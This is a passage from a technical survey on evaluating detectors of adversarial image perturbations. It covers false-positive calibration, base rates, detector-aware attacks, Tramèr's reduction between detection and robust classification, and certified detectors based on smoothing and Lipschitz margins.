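Even when the pictures stay the same, 100 calibration pictures are too few for a 2% target because the threshold depends on the two or three highest counts. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 7%, so the paper's claim that this procedure keeps false positives to at most 2% is too strong.

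Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, proposes a detector that needs no training and no access to the classifier. It measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, relative to the overall brightness of the picture:

$$T(x) = \frac{\text{sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels}}{\text{sum of squared pixel values}}$$

This is a simplified version, since Corbino computes the differences with more accurate formulas that use several neighbours. Many perturbations look like fine-grained noise, which raises *T*. The threshold is again a percentile of the scores of clean pictures.

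Corbino tested the detector on a single photograph of peppers. The fast gradient sign method raised *T* to 4.1 to 5.0 times its clean value, and projected gradient descent raised it to 1.9 to 2.2 times. A smooth perturbation with the same maximum change left *T* within 1% of its clean value, so the detector responds to fine detail, not just to the size of the change.

These ratios are not enough to calculate a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which also depends on how much *T* varies among clean pictures. Gravel, for example, has much more fine detail than a clear sky. If *T* varies by more than a factor of two among ordinary photographs, a threshold high enough to pass most of them could also pass the perturbed peppers.

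### Flagging batches instead of single pictures

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test whether a batch of pictures contains perturbed ones, without identifying which ones. They compare the batch with a reference set of clean pictures by measuring how widely the classifier's internal features are spread over the batch and how much each picture's features vary when small random noise is added.

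The threshold comes from a permutation test:

1. Compute the combined difference between the batch and the reference set.
2. Pool all the pictures and divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the difference between these groups, and repeat with 100 random divisions.
4. Flag the batch if the original difference is above the 95th percentile of the random ones.

If the batch is clean and comes from the same source as the reference set, the original division is statistically no different from a random one, so the test flags the batch at most 5% of the time. This false-alarm rate is per batch, so it is hard to compare with a rate per picture. For 50,000 clean pictures in batches of 50, it allows about 50 false alarms, while a detector with a 5% rate per picture would raise about 2,500. But each batch alarm covers 50 clean pictures, so about 2,500 clean pictures are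 affected in both cases.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 4 grey levels, USAD flagged every batch of ten perturbed pictures when the attack ignored the detector. When the attack took the detector into account, USAD flagged 81.8% of fully perturbed batches of ten and 99.8% of fully perturbed batches of 20. In batches of 50 with only a fifth of the pictures perturbed, the detection rate for the attack that ignored the detector fell to 35%.

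Larger batches help, but only up to a point. For a reference set of *n* pictures and a batch of *m*, the evidence grows roughly with

$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\eta^2$$

where η is the perturbed share of the batch. Halving this share therefore requires about four times as much data. The fraction also never exceeds *n*, however large the batch is. With 100 reference pictures and 10% of the batch perturbed, raising the batch size from 50 to 1,000 increased detection from 65% to 96%, for perturbations of up to 8 grey levels. With only 1% perturbed, USAD flagged 6.7% of the batches of 1,000, barely more than the 5% it may flag when all the pictures are clean.

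USAD can also flag clean images from a new source. USAD's two statistics, used separately, flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of clean batches from CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

### Base rates

The precision of a detector depends on how common perturbed inputs are, which is their base rate. If π is the base rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate, then

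$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose a detector catches 90% of perturbed pictures and flags 5% of clean ones. On a balanced test set, its precision is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or 94.7%. If only one picture in 1,000 is perturbed, then 100,000 pictures include 100 perturbed ones, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are correct, so the precision is about 1.8%.

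The detector has the same ROC curve and AUC in both cases. Ignoring the difference between the cases is the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Stefan Axelsson with pointing this out for network intrusion detection in 2000 and argues that the field still has no clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate needs to be. The table gives the precision at a 90% detection rate.

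| False-positive rate | Half of inputs perturbed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.7% | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 98.9% | 47.6% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90.1% | 47.4% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of base rates, because the true base rate is rarely known. It also suggests running the detector only at important decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the inputs. Low precision may be acceptable if a false alarm causes little inconvenience, such as a phone call before a large money transfer.

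Showing that a detector has a very low false-positive rate takes many clean images. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* clean images, its false-positive rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A test with 100 clean images, like the SAEgis tests, can therefore show at best that the rate is below about 3%.

The detector in *VoteAlign* (2026) flagged 27 of 100,000 clean images, a false-positive rate of 0.027%, with a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.037%. At the same threshold, it caught between 99.48% and 100% of the images from five attacks. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, even the lowest of these detection rates would give a precision of about 79%, far higher than a detector with a 5% false-positive rate could reach. However, *VoteAlign* tested eight detectors on the same attacked images and did not tailor the attack to each detector.

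### What the attackers knew and which attacks counted

Detection rates from different papers are comparable only if the attackers had similar knowledge and the researchers counted the same attacks. An attacker may have no access to the target model, know only the classifier, or know both the classifier and the detector. The SAEgis tests used transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares the image on other models.

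| Test | Knew the classifier | Knew the detector | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Verify* | Yes | Yes | Left out |
| SAEgis | No | No | No stated check |
| USAD, ordinary attack | Yes | No | Left out, by its stated rule |
| USAD, detector-aware attack | Yes | Yes | Left out, by its stated rule |
| Corbino's detector | Yes | No | Both attacks succeeded |

In *Learning to Verify*, each test used 1,000 perturbed pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack and put in the attacker's chosen class afterwards. Zhou and colleagues also say they test on pictures that fool the classifier, but they report making 10,000 perturbed copies from the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Every attack would have had to succeed for all the copies to qualify, so it is unclear how strictly they applied this rule. *Provable Adversarial Detection* divides the number of detected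 pictures by the total number of adversarial inputs.

These choices can change the result considerably. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on 500 of 1,000 pictures, and the detector flags 250 of the successful attempts and 450 of the failed ones. The detection rate is 70% over all attempts but only 50% over the successful ones. The share of all attempts that fool the classifier and also escape the detector is 25%. The 50% figure best describes the detector's value against harmful inputs, and the 25% figure describes the whole system.

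Earlier detectors often scored far lower against informed attackers. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) found that such attacks cut some detectors' average AUC from 1.00 to 0.13 or less. The pattern continued in 2026, when one version of GeoDetect had an AUC of 0.998 on picture-and-caption data against an ordinary attack but 0.514, close to guessing, against a detector-aware one. Other versions did better, but Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' conclusion that the method remains reliable across all the models they tested is too strong.

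### Why a detector-aware score is an upper bound

A detector protects a picture in the worst case only if it flags every perturbation within the limit that would make the classifier err. Call this set of perturbations *S*(*x*). An attack tries to find one member of the set, δ*, that the detector does not flag. If flag(·) is 1 for a flagged picture and 0 otherwise, then, averaged over the pictures on which the attack fools the classifier,

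$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{\delta \in S(x)} \text{flag}(x+\delta)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{flag}(x+\delta^{*})\big]$$

The measured detection rate is an upper bound on the worst-case rate, and the two are equal only if the attack finds an unflagged perturbation whenever one exists. Knowing how the detector works improves the attack's search, but the search can still miss such perturbations. Theory suggests that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification.

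USAD's detection rate can depend heavily on the attack. It flagged 99.8% of batches of only 20 pictures under one detector-aware attack, but 44.8% of batches of 50 under another. Each figure is an upper bound on the detection rate for the perturbations that attack was allowed to use.

In *Learning to Verify*, the detection rates for three ℓ∞ attacks were within 1.3 percentage points of one another on each dataset, so it is less likely that one of the attacks failed for a technical reason. But all three search in similar ways, so they could all miss the same perturbations. Each attack also had to make the classifier predict a particular wrong class. An attacker who accepts any wrong class has more perturbations to choose from, so the worst-case detection rate for that attacker can only be the same or lower.

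Averages from separate attacks can also overstate the protection of individual pictures. Suppose a detector catches each of two attacks on 39% of the pictures in a test set. If it catches both attacks on the same 39%, an attacker who can choose either attack for each picture still faces a detection rate of 39%. If the two groups do not overlap, at least one attack evades the detector on every picture, so the detection rate falls to zero when the attacker chooses the better attack for each picture.

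## How detection rates and certified radii constrain each other

Attacks give only an upper bound on a detector's worst-case detection rate, but theorems linking detectors to classifiers provide some of the missing information. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector that works at distance ε can be converted into a classifier that is robust at ε/2 without rejecting any inputs, and that the reverse conversion is also possible. Researchers can therefore compare claims about detectors with what they know about classifiers, and turn certified radii into guarantees about detection.

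### Robust accuracy with rejection

Tramèr treats the classifier and the detector as one system *F*, which returns either a class or a rejection, written ⊥. The system succeeds on a picture *x* with correct label *y* if it labels the clean picture correctly and, for every perturbed copy within distance ε, either returns *y* or rejects. Robust accuracy with rejection is the share of pictures on which it succeeds:

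$$A^{\text{rej}}_{\varepsilon}(F) = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\Big(F(x)=y \ \text{ and } \ F(\hat{x})\in\{y,\bot\} \ \text{ for all } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x,\hat{x})\le\varepsilon\Big)$$

The distance *d* can be ℓ2, ℓ∞ or any other metric. Rejecting a perturbed image counts as a success, however small the perturbation, but rejecting a clean image counts as a failure, so a system that rejects everything scores zero. Ordinary robust accuracy is defined the same way, but without the option to reject.

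### From a detector to a classifier

Given such a system *F*, Tramèr builds a classifier *C* that always answers:

1. Run *F* on the incoming picture *x̂*. If *F* returns a class, return that class.
2. If *F* rejects, search all the inputs within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that *F* accepts, and return its class.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose *F* succeeds on *x* at distance ε, and an attacker moves *x* to some *x̂* at most ε/2 away. If *F* accepts *x̂*, its label must be *y*, because *x̂* is well within ε of *x*. If *F* rejects *x̂*, the search cannot come up empty, since *x* itself is within ε/2 of *x̂* and *F* accepts it. The search may find a different accepted input *x′*, but by the triangle inequality

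$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

so *F* gives *x′* the label *y* as well. *C* is therefore correct everywhere within ε/2 of every picture on which *F* succeeds, and its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least *F*'s robust accuracy with rejection at ε. On clean pictures *C* is at least as accurate as *F*, because it copies every answer that *F* gives.

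Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a code can detect *n* errors in a message, any two valid messages differ in more than *n* places, so a receiver can correct up to *n*/2 errors by choosing the nearest valid message.

*C* is fully specified, but in general nobody could run it because the search is too hard. *F* is usually a neural network, so the inputs it accepts form a region with no convenient shape, and a search that follows gradients can get stuck. The clean picture is the only input that the proof guarantees *F* will accept, and the searcher does not have it. Trying just two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture would mean testing about 10⁹²⁵ candidates.

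Known limits on classifiers carry over to detectors all the same. If every classifier with a certain clean accuracy must have a robust error of at least β at distance ε, every detector with that clean accuracy must have a robust error with rejection of at least β at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper gives the distance as ε/2 here, which does not follow from the theorem.)

### An audit of published detectors

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. One is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4 grey levels in each pixel value. The other can reject inputs, and has 90% robust accuracy with rejection against changes of up to 8 grey levels. Researchers would immediately doubt the first claim, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at the time. If running time is ignored, the second claim implies the first, even though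 it sounds more modest.

Tramèr then applied the same reasoning to 14 published detectors. Most of the papers did not report robust accuracy with rejection, so he used a lower bound:

$$A^{\text{rej}}_{\varepsilon} \ge 1 - (\text{false-positive rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{classifier's error rate})$$

The bound is pessimistic because it counts a picture twice if, for example, the classifier mislabels it and the detector flags the clean version. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, the three rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves 56%.

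The claimed results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any that then existed. The table shows some of the comparisons, including those for the other two detectors.

| Dataset and norm | ε | Claimed, with rejection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 4.2 | 99% | 72% | No |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% | No |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% | No |
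| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 66% | 79% | Yes |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 10/255 | 76% | 30% | No |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 30% | 55% | Yes |

Some of the 12 failed narrowly and others by a wide margin. One narrow failure was an ImageNet detector with a claimed 7%, against 5% for the best classifier. Raghuram and colleagues also tested their detector on MNIST with an ℓ2 limit of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can replace most images with a real image of another class.

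The claims were inflated mainly because most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Tramèr treats their detection rates as estimates of worst-case performance, and the theorem shows how unlikely those estimates are to be correct. The theorem does not prove them wrong, but stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

The check is just as easy to apply to newer work, such as the verifier in *Learning to Verify*, which missed 57.2% of ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and flagged 5.55% of clean images. The bound for this verifier is less than 38% at 8 grey levels, far below 79%, so the result is plausible. The figures for the best classifiers date from 2022, so an audit of current detectors should use current classifiers.

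### The objection about running time

The classifier *C* may be impossible to run in practice, so a critic can deny that a good detector implies anything surprising. Perhaps detection is easy on an ordinary computer, while robust classification is easy only with unlimited computing time.

Tramèr replies that both constructions use the trained system unchanged and need no more training data. So if scarce data makes robust classification hard at some distance, it makes detection equally hard at twice that distance. Some evidence suggests that data is the bottleneck. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for one synthetic task, greater robustness requires more data regardless of computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the errors come from failing to generalise to new ones. *C*'s unlimited computing time also applies only when it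 classifies inputs, not during training.

This argument rests on what researchers know how to do, and Tramèr accepts that the question is open. Theorists have constructed artificial tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient learner can find one, and the theorem does not rule out an efficient detector for such tasks.

Later theory covers parties with limited computing power. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proved that defending by detection and defending by answering correctly are equivalent for classification. For generative tasks, where a question can have many correct answers, they constructed a case in which, under cryptographic assumptions, it is possible to defend by answering correctly but not by detection.

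In the revised paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) no longer include the equivalence in the abstract. They instead prove that every learnable classification task has either a defence or a single attack that fools all defenders, provided the winning side has roughly the square of the other side's resources. They also prove that computation after the input arrives can make a defence strictly stronger, but again only for specially built generative tasks. Their proof for classification relies on the fact that two correct labels must agree, so a disagreement reveals an error, whereas two different answers to a generative task may both be right.

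Gluch and colleagues let the attacker submit any input, not just a slightly perturbed image, and their defence only has to flag attacks at a different rate from natural inputs, not catch each one. Their results therefore do not settle the objection to Tramèr's theorem. On real images, the evidence supports Tramèr. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues of defences that do extra computation on each input image. Under attacks designed for them, none of these defences was more robust than an ordinary fixed defence, and all were slower. An implausible detection claim therefore warrants suspicion, but its implausibility does not prove it false.

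### From a classifier to a detector

The converse construction starts with a classifier *C*. It accepts an input if *C* gives the same class to every point within ε/2 of it, and rejects it otherwise.

Let *x* be a clean picture that *C* labels correctly, with no change of label within ε/2, so the detector accepts it. Suppose an attacker moves it to *x̂*, at most ε away, and the detector accepts *x̂* too. The midpoint *m* = (*x* + *x̂*)/2 is within ε/2 of both pictures. *C*'s label is constant within that distance of each, so *m* must have the same label as *x* and the same label as *x̂*. *C* therefore labels *x̂* correctly, which means an attacker can get the picture rejected but cannot get it accepted with a wrong label.

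The detector's robust accuracy with rejection at ε is at least *C*'s robust accuracy at ε/2. But its clean accuracy may be much lower than *C*'s, because it rejects every clean image within ε/2 of a decision boundary. Building a classifier from a detector does not reduce clean accuracy in this way.

Deciding whether the class is constant within ε/2 is again infeasible for most networks, but the detector can instead accept an image when a certificate guarantees a radius of at least ε/2. If the certificate guarantees less than that for an image whose class is constant within ε/2, the detector rejects the image unnecessarily, which does not add any wrong answers.

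Published certificates fit this pattern closely. Tramèr compares a 2020 classifier, which had 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4 grey levels, with a purpose-built 2021 detector, which certified 37% with rejection at 8. At twice those distances, the figures are 33% for the classifier and 32% for the detector. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because unlimited computing clearly helps with certification by making it possible to check every point in the ball.

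Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Two Heads are Better than One* that researchers have mostly used the theorems to cast doubt on detectors. Their paper uses the converse constructively, for a defender who sees a whole batch of unlabelled test images before answering. They prove that adding rejection in that setting can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to guarantee robustness.

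### A smoothing certificate used as a detector

CERTIFY makes the check practical for a smoothed classifier. With a threshold of 1.0, the classifier returns its label when the certified radius is at least 1.0 and rejects the input otherwise. Cohen and colleagues' σ = 0.50 classifier has a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1.0 on ImageNet. By the midpoint argument, its robust accuracy with rejection is also 37% against perturbations shorter than 2.0. The table applies the same argument to other thresholds, with the best of the 2019 classifiers in each column.

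| Threshold | Protects against perturbations below | With rejection | Certified without rejection at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 49% | 37% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 37% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 29% | 12% |

The later classifier with a diffusion denoiser, which certified 54.3% at radius 1.0, likewise has a robust accuracy of 54.3% with rejection below 2.0.

The σ = 0.50 classifier labels 57% of clean pictures correctly with some certified radius, but only 37% correctly with a radius of at least 1.0, the detector's threshold. The detector therefore rejects 20% of clean pictures even though the classifier labels them correctly, which is about a third of its correct answers. It also rejects many of the remaining 43%, on which the classifier is wrong or abstains. The total false-positive rate is between 20% and 63%, compared with the 5% target for the 2026 detectors.

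Sampling error weakens the guarantee slightly. Each run of CERTIFY has up to a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large, and an attacker can keep submitting pictures until that happens. If every submission had the full 0.1% chance, an attacker who submitted 1,000 pictures would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An operator who expects repeated attempts can set a lower failure probability, but this makes the certified radii slightly smaller.

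### The price of rejecting perturbed pictures

Robust accuracy with rejection does not penalize a classifier for rejecting a perturbed image. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a human to take over. They tested CCAT, a detector based on the network's confidence, on MNIST. It rejected only 1.82% of clean digits and had a robust accuracy with rejection of 75.5% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4. Yet for 99.3% of the digits, it rejected some perturbation no larger than 0.02, a twentieth of that limit. An attacker could use such small changes to trigger rejections and shut the system down.

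Chen and colleagues therefore require a correct answer for perturbations up to a size *a*, and allow rejection only between *a* and ε. For two classes, they prove that a detector that rejects everything within *t* of a boundary meets this requirement on every picture that the original classifier labels correctly out to a distance of

$$\max(a+t,\ \varepsilon-t)$$

With *a* = 0 and *t* = ε/2, this is Tramèr's ε/2. They also prove that, for some data, no detector can do better.

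Smoothing certificates also satisfy the stricter requirement. The proof of the smoothing theorem shows that a perturbation δ lowers the radius by at most its length ‖δ‖₂, so an image with a radius of 1.5 still has a radius of at least 1.0 after any perturbation of length 0.5. If inputs with a radius below 1.0 are rejected, the 29% of ImageNet images that the σ = 0.50 classifier certifies at 1.5 are classified correctly under all perturbations of length up to 0.5, apart from sampling error. Under perturbations of length between 0.5 and 2.5, they are either classified correctly or rejected.

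For networks without a certificate, Chen and colleagues replace the check with a short attack. Their detector runs ten steps of projected gradient descent on the incoming image and rejects it if the label changes. On CIFAR-10 they limited the search to about 1.4 grey levels, so that the detector would reject about 5% of the clean images that the classifier gets right. Against attacks designed for it, the better version of the detector reached 57.1% robust accuracy with rejection at 8 grey levels, compared with 50.0% for the best earlier method. Tramèr's check gives no reason to suspect this result, but the 57.1% is still only an upper bound on the detector's true robust accuracy.

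### Certified detectors in 2026

If the system would reject a clean picture, Tramèr's measure also leaves out what happens to perturbed copies of it. Suppose a picture is 0.2 from a boundary. With a perturbation of 2.0, an attacker can push it up to 1.8 past the boundary, where a detector with a threshold of 1.0 may accept it and give the user the wrong label. This doesn't change the score, because the clean picture already counts as a failure.

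*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by requiring its certified detector to flag every perturbation up to ε that changes the label, whatever the original picture. The threshold must then be ε instead of ε/2. If a perturbation of length at most ε has changed the label, the original picture lies within ε of the perturbed one and has a different label, so the class is not constant within ε of the perturbed picture. For smoothing at ε = 2.0, the stricter threshold reduces the share of clean ImageNet pictures that the system answers correctly from 37% to 19%.

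Instead of smoothing, Zhang and colleagues use a network's Lipschitz constant *L*, a limit on how far its output can move per unit of change in the input. Let the margin *q* be the gap between the highest class score and the next. An ℓ2 perturbation has to close this gap to change the label, which takes a length of at least *q*/(√2*L*). The detector therefore flags a picture when

$$q(\hat{x}) < \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$$

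For SortNet, a network built so that *L* = 1, this guarantees a detection rate of 100%. On CIFAR-10, the detector also flagged 10.5% of clean pictures at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. (The paper's discussion gives 35–41% at 0.5, but its table assigns those rates to approximate detectors that lack the full guarantee.)

The paper presents these rates as a large improvement over a rule that flags every picture whose SortNet certificate is below ε. That rule flagged 59% of clean pictures at ε = 0.3. But the two rules are identical under the paper's formulas, because the certified radius is *q*/(√2*L*), so the difference in rates must come from how the researchers computed the radii.

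Ordinary networks have no useful known value of *L*, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it for each picture. Their simpler detector runs a ten-step attack on the incoming picture *z*, within distance ε, and obtains a second picture *z′*. It computes both margins for the class predicted at *z*, so *q*(*z′*) is negative if the label has changed. The estimate is *L′* = (*q*(*z*) − *q*(*z′*))/(√2ε), and the detector flags the picture if

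$$q(z)+q(z') \le \sqrt{2}\,L'\varepsilon = q(z)-q(z')$$

This simplifies to *q*(*z′*) ≤ 0. The detector flags a picture exactly when the short attack changes its label or produces a tie. This is Chen and colleagues' test with a larger search radius.

On 500 ImageNet images with a standard ResNet-50, this detector caught 99.5% of ordinary attacks at ε = 0.1. It flagged 9% of clean images at ε = 0.1 and 54.8% at ε = 1.0. A detector-aware attack that searched for the largest wrong-class margin lowered the detection rate at ε = 0.1 to 87.4%. A second detector, which also moves the image towards higher margins before estimating *L*, still caught 99.0%.

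The paper also describes 64–80% of the ImageNet attacks as "formally certified" for the second detector, meaning that *L′* is at least as large as a value that depends on the original clean picture. That share fell to 12–33% under the detector-aware attack, and a more thorough estimate of *L* raised it above 90%. None of these figures is a guarantee against new attacks, because a defender does not have the clean picture and a researcher can check the condition only for attacks already carried out.

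Zhang and colleagues' comparison with smoothing is also weak. They used only 512 noisy copies of each image at σ = 0.25. At the usual failure probability of 0.001, that is too few to certify a radius above about 0.55, so a threshold of 1.0 rejects every image, whatever the network. They also counted attacks that fooled the base classifier, although the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier's labels.

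One of their experiments supports Tramèr's link between the two tasks. Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 classifier underlying the second detector more robust, which lowered the detector's false-positive rate at ε = 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%, with a detection rate of at least 99%.

Neither of Tramèr's theorems covers adversarial patches, which change a small block of pixels by any amount. Two patches in opposite corners add up to a change that is not a single patch, so patch size does not obey the triangle inequality. Detection can still be certified for patches. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) counts a clean picture as certified if the detector is guaranteed to warn about every patched version that the classifier gets wrong. The share of clean pictures that meet this condition is analogous to certified accuracy.
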